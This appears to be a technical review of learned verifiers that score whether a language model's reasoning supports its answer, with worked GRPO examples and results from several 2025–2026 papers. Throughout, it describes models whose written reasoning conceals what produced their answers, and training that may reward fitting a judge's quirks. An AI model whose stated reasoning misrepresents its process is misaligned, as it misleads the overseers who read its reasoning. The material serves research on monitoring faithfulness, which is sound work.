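# Learned verifiers of consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer, and how well they track correctness

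## What does it mean to check an answer against its own reasoning?

A large language model usually answers a hard question by writing out intermediate steps, called the reasoning chain, and then stating an answer. Sometimes the answer doesn't follow from the steps, because nothing in the way a model generates text forces it to, yet people tend to read the chain as the explanation of the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to train classifiers that score whether a reasoning chain supports its answer. They use the scores to choose between answers or as a reward in further training. It is much less clear how well the scores indicate whether an answer is correct.

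*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a test in which a model watches a first-person video of someone partway through a task and picks the next action. On a golf video, the model's reasoning concluded "move the ball to the golf tee", but it answered "hit ball with club". The paper uses this to illustrate a model that often answers correctly despite incoherent reasoning, so the answer may well be correct even though the reasoning led to a different option. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a clearer example, a question about counting pillows, where the answer is definitely right but the reasoning does not support it. A grader with an answer key would give full marks, but someone reading the reasoning would not learn why the model gave that answer.

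### Consistency, correctness and faithfulness

Consistency means that the reasoning chain supports the final answer, whether or not the answer is right. Cao and colleagues count two kinds of failure: the chain points to a different answer, or it offers no real evidence for the one the model gave. (In practice their labelling is a bit looser than that. A judge model extracts the chain's conclusion and compares it with the answer, so a chain of nonsense that ends in "therefore B" passes if the answer is B.)

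Correctness means that the final answer matches the truth or a trusted reference. Faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, so it is a claim about causes inside the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) splits faithfulness into three requirements: the reasoning must contain enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), the prompt must not influence the answer by a route that the reasoning leaves out (completeness), and changing the reasoning must change the answer (necessity). The paper is motivated by a failure in which adding a misleading hint to the prompt switches the answer to match, while the reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint.

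Necessity is the hard requirement to check, because it "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Testing it requires changing or removing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual methods: asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the model did not need the reasoning.

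A consistent chain can therefore still be unfaithful. The model may have chosen B first and then written an argument for it, and *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that observation alone cannot distinguish this from genuine step-by-step reasoning. Inconsistency is stronger evidence about faithfulness than consistency is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) counts steps that contradict the final answer among the behavioural signs of unfaithfulness. This seems right, because if the chain leads to A and the answer is B, something outside the chain's stated argument produced B.

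Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs judges to treat a flawed chain of reasoning as faithful if the model's actual reasoning had the same flaws. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured unfaithfulness on mathematical and multi-hop questions (those that require combining several facts) and found only a weak or inconsistent association with whether the answer was right.

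Papers use these terms differently. *FACT-E* (2026), for instance, defines "consistency" as the probability that a chain leads to the *correct* answer, which combines two of these properties.

Consistency and correctness are the two properties that a verifier can most easily confuse. Together they give four combinations:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reasoning supports the answer** | Consistent and correct | Consistent but wrong |
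| **Reasoning does not support the answer** | Inconsistent but correct | Inconsistent and wrong |

The pillow answer belongs at the bottom left. The reasoning in bottom-right cases can be muddled, but it can also be sound. *VIDEOP2R* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly works out how a statistic changes when one student's test score goes from 79 to 89, and then picks the wrong option.

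When a model's reasoning and answer disagree, which of the two is more often right seems to vary. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that a video model tested on the MMVU benchmark gave correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of cases, and wrong reasoning with a correct answer in only 2.5%. Cao and colleagues, using different models and benchmarks, found that the answer was right more often than the reasoning when the two disagreed. Neither paper explains why the results differ.

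### What a learned verifier is

A verifier is any procedure that scores a model's output. Some verifiers are fixed rules, such as a script that compares a number with an answer key. A learned verifier is itself a model, a classifier trained on labeled outputs to predict the labels of new ones. The labels can mark whether an output is correct or whether it is consistent, and the classifier learns roughly whichever property was labeled.

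Early verifiers were trained to predict whether a solution was correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. They noted that this method marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

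One use of a verifier is selection. In best-of-N, the model generates N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, give a formula for estimating how well this works without repeating the whole draw many times. Take N answers, sort them by verifier score from the top, and let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer in position $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer in position $j$ comes out on top of a subset of size $k$ only when the other $k-1$ members all rank below it, and $\binom{N-j}{k-1}$ subsets meet that condition. Adding these up for the right answers and dividing by the number of all subsets gives the chance that the top-scoring answer in a random subset is right:

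$$P(\text{top answer right}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} c_j \binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Suppose four answers, in ranked order, are right, wrong, right and wrong. They form six pairs. The top answer is chosen in the three pairs that contain it, and the third answer is chosen in one, so best-of-2 accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. Picking at random would give 50%.

The other use is as a reward in training, where the scores change the model itself.

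The obvious input for a verifier is the text, but it can use the model's internal activity instead. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for that token, often thousands of them, called the hidden state. The hidden state contains whatever the model has computed so far that later layers may use, and most of this information never appears in the output.

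A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a language model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. With a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5) and weights of (1, 1, 2), the total is 2, which the logistic function converts to about 0.88. Training a probe means finding weights that give high totals for, say, right answers and low totals for wrong ones. The language model usually stays frozen during training.

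A reasoning chain has many tokens, so the designer of a probe has to decide which hidden states to feed it. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, average the hidden states over the whole written rationale and pass the average to a single linear layer. (Theirs is not a pure probe, because they train the language model along with it so that the information becomes easier to read.)

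### Training on a reward: RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a method in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check of its output supplies the reward. The model in training is the policy. The algorithm that *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes as the workhorse is Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO for short. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

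1. The policy generates a group of G responses to the same question.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward. In the simplest set-up, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, that is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the policy so that better-than-average responses become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

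The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

In a group of four responses to a multiple-choice question whose right answer is B, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Response | Reasoning concludes | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
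| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | A | A | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | C | C | 0 | −0.58 |

Every token in a response, including the reasoning tokens, receives that response's advantage. So the update makes the mistaken argument for A in response 1 more likely and the sound argument for B in response 2 less likely. Averaged over many questions, training presumably still favors good reasoning, since it leads to right answers more often.

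The size of the effect depends on the group. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If one response in eight is right, its advantage rises to 2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, treats this as a known bias: dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) connects the bias to reasoning, because on a hard question a single lucky answer can dominate the update. (Full versions of GRPO also limit how far one update can move the policy, and many penalise drift away from a reference model. Neither feature looks at whether the reasoning supports the answer.)

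### Why anyone wants a consistency score

The first reason is the backwards signal described above. Checking only the answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised, and there is decent evidence that this matters in practice. After ordinary GRPO training, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning and answer agreed only 57.9% of the time on their video benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared a model before and after GRPO and saw consistency fall from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a visual maths benchmark, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU. Those drops are small, but Cao and colleagues examined about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training and found that inconsistency persisted throughout and often grew. All of these experiments used models that take images or video as well as text, so they are weaker evidence about text-only models.

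Another attraction of judging consistency is that it needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions whose answers nobody knows. The judge only has to compare the model's reasoning with its answer, which looks fairly tractable. In a pilot for *VIDEOP2R*, human annotators read 400 reasoning chains and judged which option each one favoured. They agreed 95% of the time, and most disagreements came where the reasoning was unclear and the model seemed to be guessing. The language model Claude 3.7 reached 96.5% accuracy on the same task. Cao and colleagues use a much smaller classifier.

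Most of the people who built these rewards still used an answer key. Cao and colleagues add their consistency score to a correctness reward. Chen and colleagues give a consistency bonus only to correct answers, to avoid reinforcing "consistent-but-wrong" reasoning. Huang and colleagues likewise reserve their largest bonus for correct answers. Training on consistency without an answer key is a different and riskier proposal.

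*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter verifier, which examines every step and accepts the chain only if each one is a legitimate inference from the problem and the steps before it. It would reject a chain with a false step in the middle, which a consistency verifier can accept provided the answer follows from the chain's conclusion.

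### Measuring a verifier's mistakes

Researchers use two error rates to measure how well a verifier's score tracks correctness. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. For example, a verifier might check 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If it accepts 54 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its false negative rate is 6/60, or 10%, and its false positive rate is 10/40, or 25%.

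A single number, Youden's index or J, combines them:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

In the example, J is 0.65. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything would be 60% accurate here, but its J is 0 because it accepts every wrong answer as well as every right one. A coin flip also has a J of 0. A negative J means the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Leniency alone does not make J negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a weak set of tests can accept too much and still separate right from wrong on average. Rad and colleagues argue that the sign of J determines whether training on the verifier helps or hurts.

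J applies to yes-or-no decisions, but many verifiers output a score instead. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 accepts one wrong answer, while a threshold of 0.8 rejects one right answer. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Here the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance.

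(One trap is that AUROC usually pools answers to many different questions. A score that merely detects easy questions can do well on it and be useless for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same question.)

These measures can be applied to consistency itself. Cao and colleagues took a model trained with ordinary GRPO and sorted its responses to PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, by consistency and correctness. They found 62.55% consistent and correct, 20.95% consistent but wrong, 12.90% inconsistent but correct, and 3.60% inconsistent and wrong. A check that accepted only the consistent responses would have a false positive rate of 85% (20.95/24.55) and a false negative rate of 17% (12.90/75.45). That makes J about −0.02, so for this model on this benchmark, an answer's agreement with its own reasoning gave essentially no information about whether it was right.

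## How is a classifier trained to judge whether reasoning supports an answer?

GPT-5 produced the consistency labels for that last calculation. Labeling responses this way is practical for a one-off analysis, but it would be slow and expensive during reinforcement learning, which generates several responses to every question. Cao and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to reproduce GPT-5's labels, then used its score as a reward. They call this method CORA.

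### Collecting and labelling examples

The researchers used ordinary GRPO to train four vision-language models (language models that also take images) from the Qwen family, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each one on questions about spatial relations in a picture, maths problems with images, and visual puzzles in which one element of a pattern is missing. They then took copies of each model from early, middle and late in training and had every copy answer the training questions. This produced the 719,000 responses in which they found inconsistency throughout training. Using all three stages is sensible because a model's writing changes as it trains, and a classifier trained only on late responses might misjudge early ones.

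GPT-5 labelled each response in three steps. It wrote down the conclusion that the reasoning reached, copied out the final answer, and decided whether the two meant the same thing. The instructions cover many edge cases. In the puzzles, for example, "light orange" and "orange" count as different answers. If the reasoning and the answer agree on a value that isn't among the options, the response is still consistent. If the reasoning only lists candidates or makes general statements, GPT-5 records no conclusion, and Cao and colleagues count the response as inconsistent. None of the prompts includes the correct answer, which makes it less likely that the labels just reflect whether the answer is correct.

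They drew about 90,000 of the labelled responses, sampling separately by question type, label and training stage. They trained the classifier on 80% of these and kept the rest for testing.

### The classifier and its accuracy

Cao and colleagues treat the problem as natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which a model decides whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). For example, "All three cups are red" entails "the left cup is red" but not "the left cup is full". For CORA, the premise is the question followed by the reasoning chain, and the hypothesis is a sentence of the form "The final answer is: B".

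The classifier is ModernBERT-large, an encoder, which processes a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. Its hidden state at a marker at the start of the input serves as a summary of the text, and a small two-layer network converts this summary into probabilities for "consistent" and "inconsistent". The classifier isn't a probe, because this hidden state is its own and not that of the model that wrote the reasoning. Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

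The classifier receives only text, not the image, so it cannot check whether the reasoning describes the image accurately.

On the held-out pairs, the classifier agreed with GPT-5 87.3% of the time, with large differences between types of question:

| Type of question | Test pairs | Accuracy | Consistent pairs identified | Inconsistent pairs identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 10,014 | 81.0% | 86.1% | 75.7% |
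| Puzzles | 6,037 | 97.3% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Spatial | 2,036 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 87.4% |

The classifier does worse on maths than on puzzles. It labels about a quarter of the inconsistent maths responses as consistent, and guessing would score about 50% on this test set. Much of the gap is probably because puzzle answers are usually a single colour, number, shape or size, while a maths chain can state its conclusion in many equivalent forms.

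The puzzle figure may also be slightly inflated. There were roughly 30,000 labelled puzzle pairs but only 6,500 puzzle training questions, so a random split would put responses to the same question in both the training and held-out data. Cao and colleagues don't mention splitting by question.

A bigger issue is that the 87.3% measures agreement with GPT-5. A good classifier would learn any systematic mistake GPT-5 makes. GPT-5 also produced the inconsistency rates in the final results, so the same mistake would appear there as an improvement. Cao and colleagues report no human check of the labels. Evidence from other papers on whether language models do this job well is mixed. Claude 3.7 did it well in the *VIDEOP2R* pilot, but in *CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a graduate's judgements of 200 responses to legal and medical exam questions had a correlation of only 0.61 with DeepSeek-V3's.

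The test responses also came from models that had never been trained with this classifier's score as a reward. Once the score is used that way, training changes what the policy writes while the classifier stays fixed, so the accuracy measured beforehand may not hold.

### Turning the score into a reward

During reinforcement learning, each response receives a task reward for a correct answer and proper formatting. It also receives a consistency reward, which is the classifier's probability of "consistent" multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The obvious approach is to add the two rewards and let GRPO normalise the total.

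A problem arises because correctness is binary while the classifier's score is continuous. Suppose all four responses in a group are right and the classifier scores them 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. Their task rewards are identical, so they differ only slightly, in consistency, but GRPO's normalisation turns those differences into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. By comparison, correctness rewards alone give advantages of ±1 in a group with two right answers and two wrong ones. Cao and colleagues argue that the consistency score can therefore dominate late in training, when responses to a question often differ little in correctness.

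Their solution is to normalise the two rewards separately and then add the results:

$$A_i = \alpha A_i^{\text{task}} + \beta A_i^{\text{cons}}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{task}}$ and $A_i^{\text{cons}}$ are ordinary GRPO advantages, each computed from one of the two rewards alone. A tiny constant added to each standard deviation prevents division by zero. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $\alpha$ is always 1, while $\beta$ is 0.5 for maths and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions. Separate normalisation still magnifies trivial differences in score, but $\beta$ limits their effect. In the example, the task part is now zero, and the largest weighted consistency advantage is 0.67 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

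CORA also varies the consistency reward over time. A warm-up period leaves it off at first, so that the model can learn to solve the problems. A decay schedule then shrinks $\lambda$, to stop the consistency reward from dominating later on. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the settings were:

- Spatial questions: off for 200 steps, then a weight of 0.3 that halves every 40 steps. The reward stops when the weight falls below 0.05, which takes about 103 steps.
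- Maths: on from the start with a weight of 1, halving every 183 steps. It falls below 0.05 after about 790 steps.
- Puzzles: off for 400 steps, then a constant weight of 1.

The decay doesn't seem to work as Cao and colleagues intend. Halving $\lambda$ halves every consistency reward in the group, but it also halves their standard deviation. Normalisation divides one by the other, so the weight cancels out, apart from the constant's negligible effect. Unless the code departs from the formula, the consistency reward keeps its full influence until the weight reaches the threshold, and then has none.

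### What happened to accuracy and consistency

Cao and colleagues compared CORA with ordinary GRPO for four models on five benchmarks. The inconsistency rate fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15. These are the results for the model that did best overall and for the smallest one, in percent, with ordinary GRPO before the arrow and CORA after it:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B inconsistency | Qwen2-VL-2B accuracy | Qwen2-VL-2B inconsistency |
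| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVBench (spatial) | 77.8 → 78.2 | 8.1 → 7.4 | 68.1 → 68.4 | 17.8 → 12.4 |
| MathVision | 13.0 → 17.0 | 15.8 → 8.3 | 15.4 → 11.7 | 47.0 → 54.8 |
| MathVista | 67.9 → 69.3 | 9.9 → 6.5 | 46.1 → 47.0 | 74.9 → 55.5 |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 → 76.6 | 16.3 → 3.4 | 51.1 → 63.4 | 100 → 99.9 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 → 31.8 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 29.4 → 28.3 | 96.6 → 99.1 |

The small model became less accurate and less consistent on MathVision and AlgoPuzzleVQA. The 3-billion-parameter model lost about a point of accuracy on PuzzleVQA, and its inconsistency on MathVista rose from 10.1% to 15.1%, although its accuracy there improved. The older 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-VL-7B, had two very small accuracy losses, but on PuzzleVQA its inconsistency fell from 30.2% to 5.0% and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete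 or empty reasoning, which leaves little reasoning for a consistency reward to score.

The paper also concludes that lower inconsistency goes with higher accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. The largest accuracy gain, 12 points for the smallest model on PuzzleVQA, came where nearly every response stayed inconsistent, so better agreement between reasoning and answer can't explain it. The median change in accuracy across the 20 comparisons is about half a point, and the paper gives no error bars. CORA clearly makes the larger models more consistent, as judged by GPT-5, but its effect on their accuracy is much less certain.

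An ablation that removed one component at a time from the Qwen2.5-VL-7B version shows that pushing harder on consistency can lower accuracy. Adding the rewards together before normalising gave very high consistency on some benchmarks, with inconsistency of 1.2% on CVBench and 0.5% on MathVista. But this version was less accurate than CORA on all five benchmarks, and less accurate than ordinary GRPO with no consistency reward on three of them. On CVBench, accuracy was 76.1% with the summed reward, 77.8% with ordinary GRPO and 78.2% with CORA.

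Cao and colleagues also report accuracy among the consistent responses alone, which is close to what someone relying on a consistency check would want to know. CORA's figure was slightly lower than ordinary GRPO's on CVBench (80.0% against 80.5%), MathVista (73.2% against 74.8%) and MathVision (26.4% against 27.2%), and slightly higher on the two puzzle benchmarks. Training for consistency enlarged the group of consistent responses without making its members noticeably more reliable. (The MathVision numbers need some care. If 92% of responses were consistent and 26% of those were right, overall accuracy should be at least 24%, but it is 17%. The inconsistency rate leaves out responses with no extractable reasoning or answer, which may account for the difference.)

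In a final test, they replaced the classifier with GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the spatial questions again. On CVBench, the results were:

| | CORA's classifier | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 75.3% |
| Inconsistent responses | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Consistent and correct | 72.3% | 71.4% |
| Consistent but wrong | 19.0% | 22.1% |

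With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model was more consistent but less accurate, again scoring below ordinary GRPO's 77.8%. Cao and colleagues suspect that a general-purpose judge draws on its own knowledge when it scores a response, which makes its signal less stable. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have put more pressure on the model to be consistent, since the summed reward in the ablation also raised consistency and lowered accuracy. One training run on one benchmark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but choosing a verifier by inconsistency rate alone would have picked the less accurate model here.

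### Entailment from evidence

Other groups use NLI models without training a new classifier, mostly for questions that come with supporting documents. In these settings, it matters a lot which text is the premise and which is the hypothesis.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer from retrieved documents with citations, or to refuse when the documents don't contain the answer. They noticed that a model would sometimes find the answer in its reasoning but still refuse. When asked about football's highest goalscorer, one model identified Josef Bican, with 805 goals, in its reasoning, but its final response was an apology for not finding an answer. They added a reward equal to an NLI model's score for whether the reasoning entails the decision to answer or refuse. This is narrower than CORA's test, because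 reasoning that leads to Bican would support the decision to answer even if the model then named a different player.

Across two models and three datasets, the reward raised agreement between reasoning and decision by 8% on average, as measured by NLI. The overall quality score, which averages the quality of answers, refusals and citations, fell in five of the six cases, by an average of 1.2%. The drop is small, but it matches the direction of CORA's ablation.

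In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evidence entails the reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning entails the answer. Their main task was to diagnose heart disease from hospital records. A complete record is too long for an NLI model to handle well, so they paired the core of the case (the main complaint and its history) with one other section at a time, such as the physical examination or an imaging report. They scored each pair as the probability that the text entails the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts it, then kept the score furthest from zero. If three sections score 0.2, 0.6 and −0.7, the result is −0.7, so one clear contradiction can outweigh moderate support elsewhere.

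They rescale this result to lie between 0 and 1, double it, and add it to rewards of up to 1 each for correctness and format. With these weights, a wrong diagnosis can earn as much as a right one. A correctly formatted wrong diagnosis whose reasoning is perfectly supported by the record earns 3 (1 for format, 0 for correctness and 2 for support). A correctly formatted right diagnosis whose reasoning the record neither supports nor contradicts also earns 3 (1 for each).

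The headline results are impressive. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, improved from 37.0 to 54.5 on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy (F1 over its top three diagnoses), and the average support for its reasoning rose from 45.3 to 77.0 on a scale from −100 to 100. But the starting point is a model with no task training at all. The ablation gives a fairer comparison, and there GRPO with only the correctness and format rewards was more accurate:

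| Model | Accuracy without evidence reward | Accuracy with it | Support without it | Support with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.2 | 49.3 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Rewarding evidence support therefore lowered accuracy by three to five points. In medicine, that loss might be acceptable in exchange for a diagnosis that a doctor can check against the record. Tamo and colleagues describe the method as improving support "without sacrificing task accuracy", which is true compared with the untrained model and supervised fine-tuning, but not compared with GRPO using only the correctness and format rewards.

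To check whether the models had merely learned the quirks of one NLI model, Tamo and colleagues scored the responses again with a different one. All five models still improved, but by less. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported had risen by 30 points for Llama-3.2-3B under the original scorer, while the largest rise for any model under the new one was 16 points. Tamo and colleagues favour the explanation that the new scorer has no biomedical training, but the gains would also shrink if the models had partly fitted to the original scorer.

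### Asking again with the options shuffled

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, checks consistency on multiple-choice questions without a separate judge. The model writes its reasoning and picks an option. The system then shuffles the options, keeps the reasoning fixed, and has the same model pick again. If the reasoning determines the answer, the model should choose the same content in its new position.

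The bonus depends on both answers:

| First and second answers | Bonus |
| --- | --- |
| Same, and right | 1 |
| Different, one of them right | 0.9 |
| Same, but wrong | 0.3 |
| Different, both wrong | 0 |

This is added to the ordinary reward for a correct first answer. A right answer that survives the shuffle earns only 0.1 more than one that doesn't, so the direct incentive for consistency among right answers is small. The 0.9 also goes to a response whose first answer was wrong and whose second was right, which gives some credit to good reasoning followed by a bad final choice. Huang and colleagues had found that this was the more common kind of mismatch in an existing video model.

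Shuffling the options also penalises a model for copying a letter from sound reasoning, which is fairly harmless. If the reasoning ends with "the answer is C" and option C now contains something else, a model that copies the letter will change its answer. Huang and colleagues noticed this in their starting model, which had learned from written examples and kept the same answer on only 12.5% of questions in VideoMME, a video benchmark. Ordinary GRPO raised that to 25.6% and ACRE to 29.6%. On MMVU, the figures were 31.4% for the starting model, 49.8% for GRPO and 74.6% for ACRE. Some of this improvement may come from a change in how the model refers to options rather than from better reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini judged consistency, which shouldn't depend on the order of the options, the gain over GRPO on MMVU was much smaller, from 79.7% to 82.8%. On MathVista, the rate rose from 81.3% to 87.5%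 with the same judge. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark found gains of 4 points on MMVU and 8 on MathVista.

Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two maths benchmarks. Most of the video gain comes from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. Huang and colleagues also compared different bonus values on MMVU, and the 65.6% came from the best combination, so it probably overstates the gain. The second pass adds little compute because it generates only an answer, and training took 5.6 GPU hours instead of 4.5.

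### Reading off which options the reasoning endorses

Almost all the evidence so far that correctness rewards reduce consistency has come from models that process images or video. Lin and colleagues found the same problem with text alone. When they trained a model on Chinese judicial exam questions with an ordinary correctness reward, the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7% to 31%.

Law and medicine have many multiple-choice exams but few expert-checked explanations, so Lin and colleagues wanted a verifier that needs no expertise. They give the question and the reasoning to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and ask which options are correct according to the reasoning. The response loses a point if those options differ from the final answer or if the reasoning contains no clear judgement. Qwen needs no additional training for this, only a few examples in the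 prompt.

Larger versions of the model caught more inconsistencies. Taking DeepSeek-V3's judgements as the standard, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 94%, the 1.5-billion version 40% and the 0.5-billion version 21%. When Lin and colleagues asked the same 7-billion-parameter model to find any error in the reasoning and used that as the reward, average accuracy was 57.8%, below the 61.1% for a plain correctness reward. This supports the idea that checking consistency is easier than checking reasoning.

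A reward like this can encourage vague or superficial reasoning, because such reasoning contains less for the checker to flag. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues start with a short stage on 500 questions that rewards the model for discussing options one at a time. When they skipped this stage, responses became much shorter and their quality fell.

The 7.5% improvement "in final accuracy" reported in the abstract refers to the share of answers that are both correct and consistent, which rose from 51.4% to 58.9% on average. Accuracy alone rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%, with a small loss in law and a gain in medicine. Even that gain depended on a separate change, recombining easy questions into harder ones during training. With the consistency reward and the preliminary stage but without the harder questions, average accuracy was 59.3%. Qualified lawyers and doctors rated the logic of 50 responses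 per field at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for responses from ordinary training.

### Predicting the reasoning from the answer

All these methods test whether the reasoning leads to the answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) instead estimates how likely the reasoning is, given the answer.

Korman trains a second language model $q$ to generate the first model's reasoning $C$ from the question $P$ and the answer $A$. To score a response, $q$ computes the average log-probability of the reasoning:

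$$s = \frac{1}{|C|+1}\,\log q(C \mid P, A)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning and the extra 1 is for the marker that ends it. A higher score means that $q$ finds this reasoning more natural for this answer.

Training $q$ only on correct responses didn't work well. Reasoning is much longer than an answer, and $q$ tended to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a second term to the loss, which compares right and wrong responses to the same question:

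$$\max\bigl(m - (\ell_+ - \ell_-),\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the average scores of the right and wrong responses, and the margin $m$ is 1. If right responses average −0.5 and wrong ones −0.9, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty disappears when the gap reaches 1.

This second term turns the consistency score into a correctness verifier, because the loss lowers the score of a wrong answer even when the reasoning fully supports it. The verifier therefore needs an answer key during training, but not afterwards.

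Korman used the score to choose the best of 32 answers from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on questions where some of the 32 were right and some were wrong. On Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target, choosing by score gave a right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting (taking the most common answer) and 86.9% for taking the response with the shortest reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rates were 76.5% for the score and 75.4% for majority voting, a difference within the noise. The score is most useful when right answers are in the minority. In those cases on GSM8K, it gave a right answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 19.3% for majority voting.

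Countdown is a favourable test for $q$, because the answer is a complete arithmetic expression that a few lines of code could check. GSM8K answers are single numbers, which contain far less information for $q$ to use, and most real questions are probably more like GSM8K. Korman used the score only for selection, so its behaviour as a training reward is unknown.

### Should a wrong answer earn a consistency reward?

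The training methods differ on whether a response has to be right before its consistency counts:

| Method | What the reward measures | What a wrong answer can earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether the reasoning makes the answer likely | Nothing |
| Sim and colleagues, citation reward | Whether the documents support a statement | Nothing |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the answer survives a shuffle | 0.3 if it does, 0.9 if the second answer is right |
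| Cao and colleagues | Whether the reasoning supports the answer | As much as a right answer |
| Lin and colleagues | Whether the reasoning endorses the chosen options | As much as a right answer |
| Tamo and colleagues | Whether the evidence supports the reasoning | As much as a right answer |
| Sim and colleagues, reasoning reward | Whether the reasoning supports answering or refusing | As much as a right answer |

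The choice matters most on hard questions. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong, and only one has reasoning that supports its answer. A correctness reward gives every response an advantage of zero, and adding a consistency bonus only for correct answers doesn't change that. The penalty that Lin and colleagues use gives the consistent response a reward of 0 and the others −1, which GRPO turns into an advantage of +1.73 for the consistent response. With a correctness reward alone, the only correct response in a group of four would get the same advantage. The model therefore learns to produce this wrong answer with reasoning that supports it.

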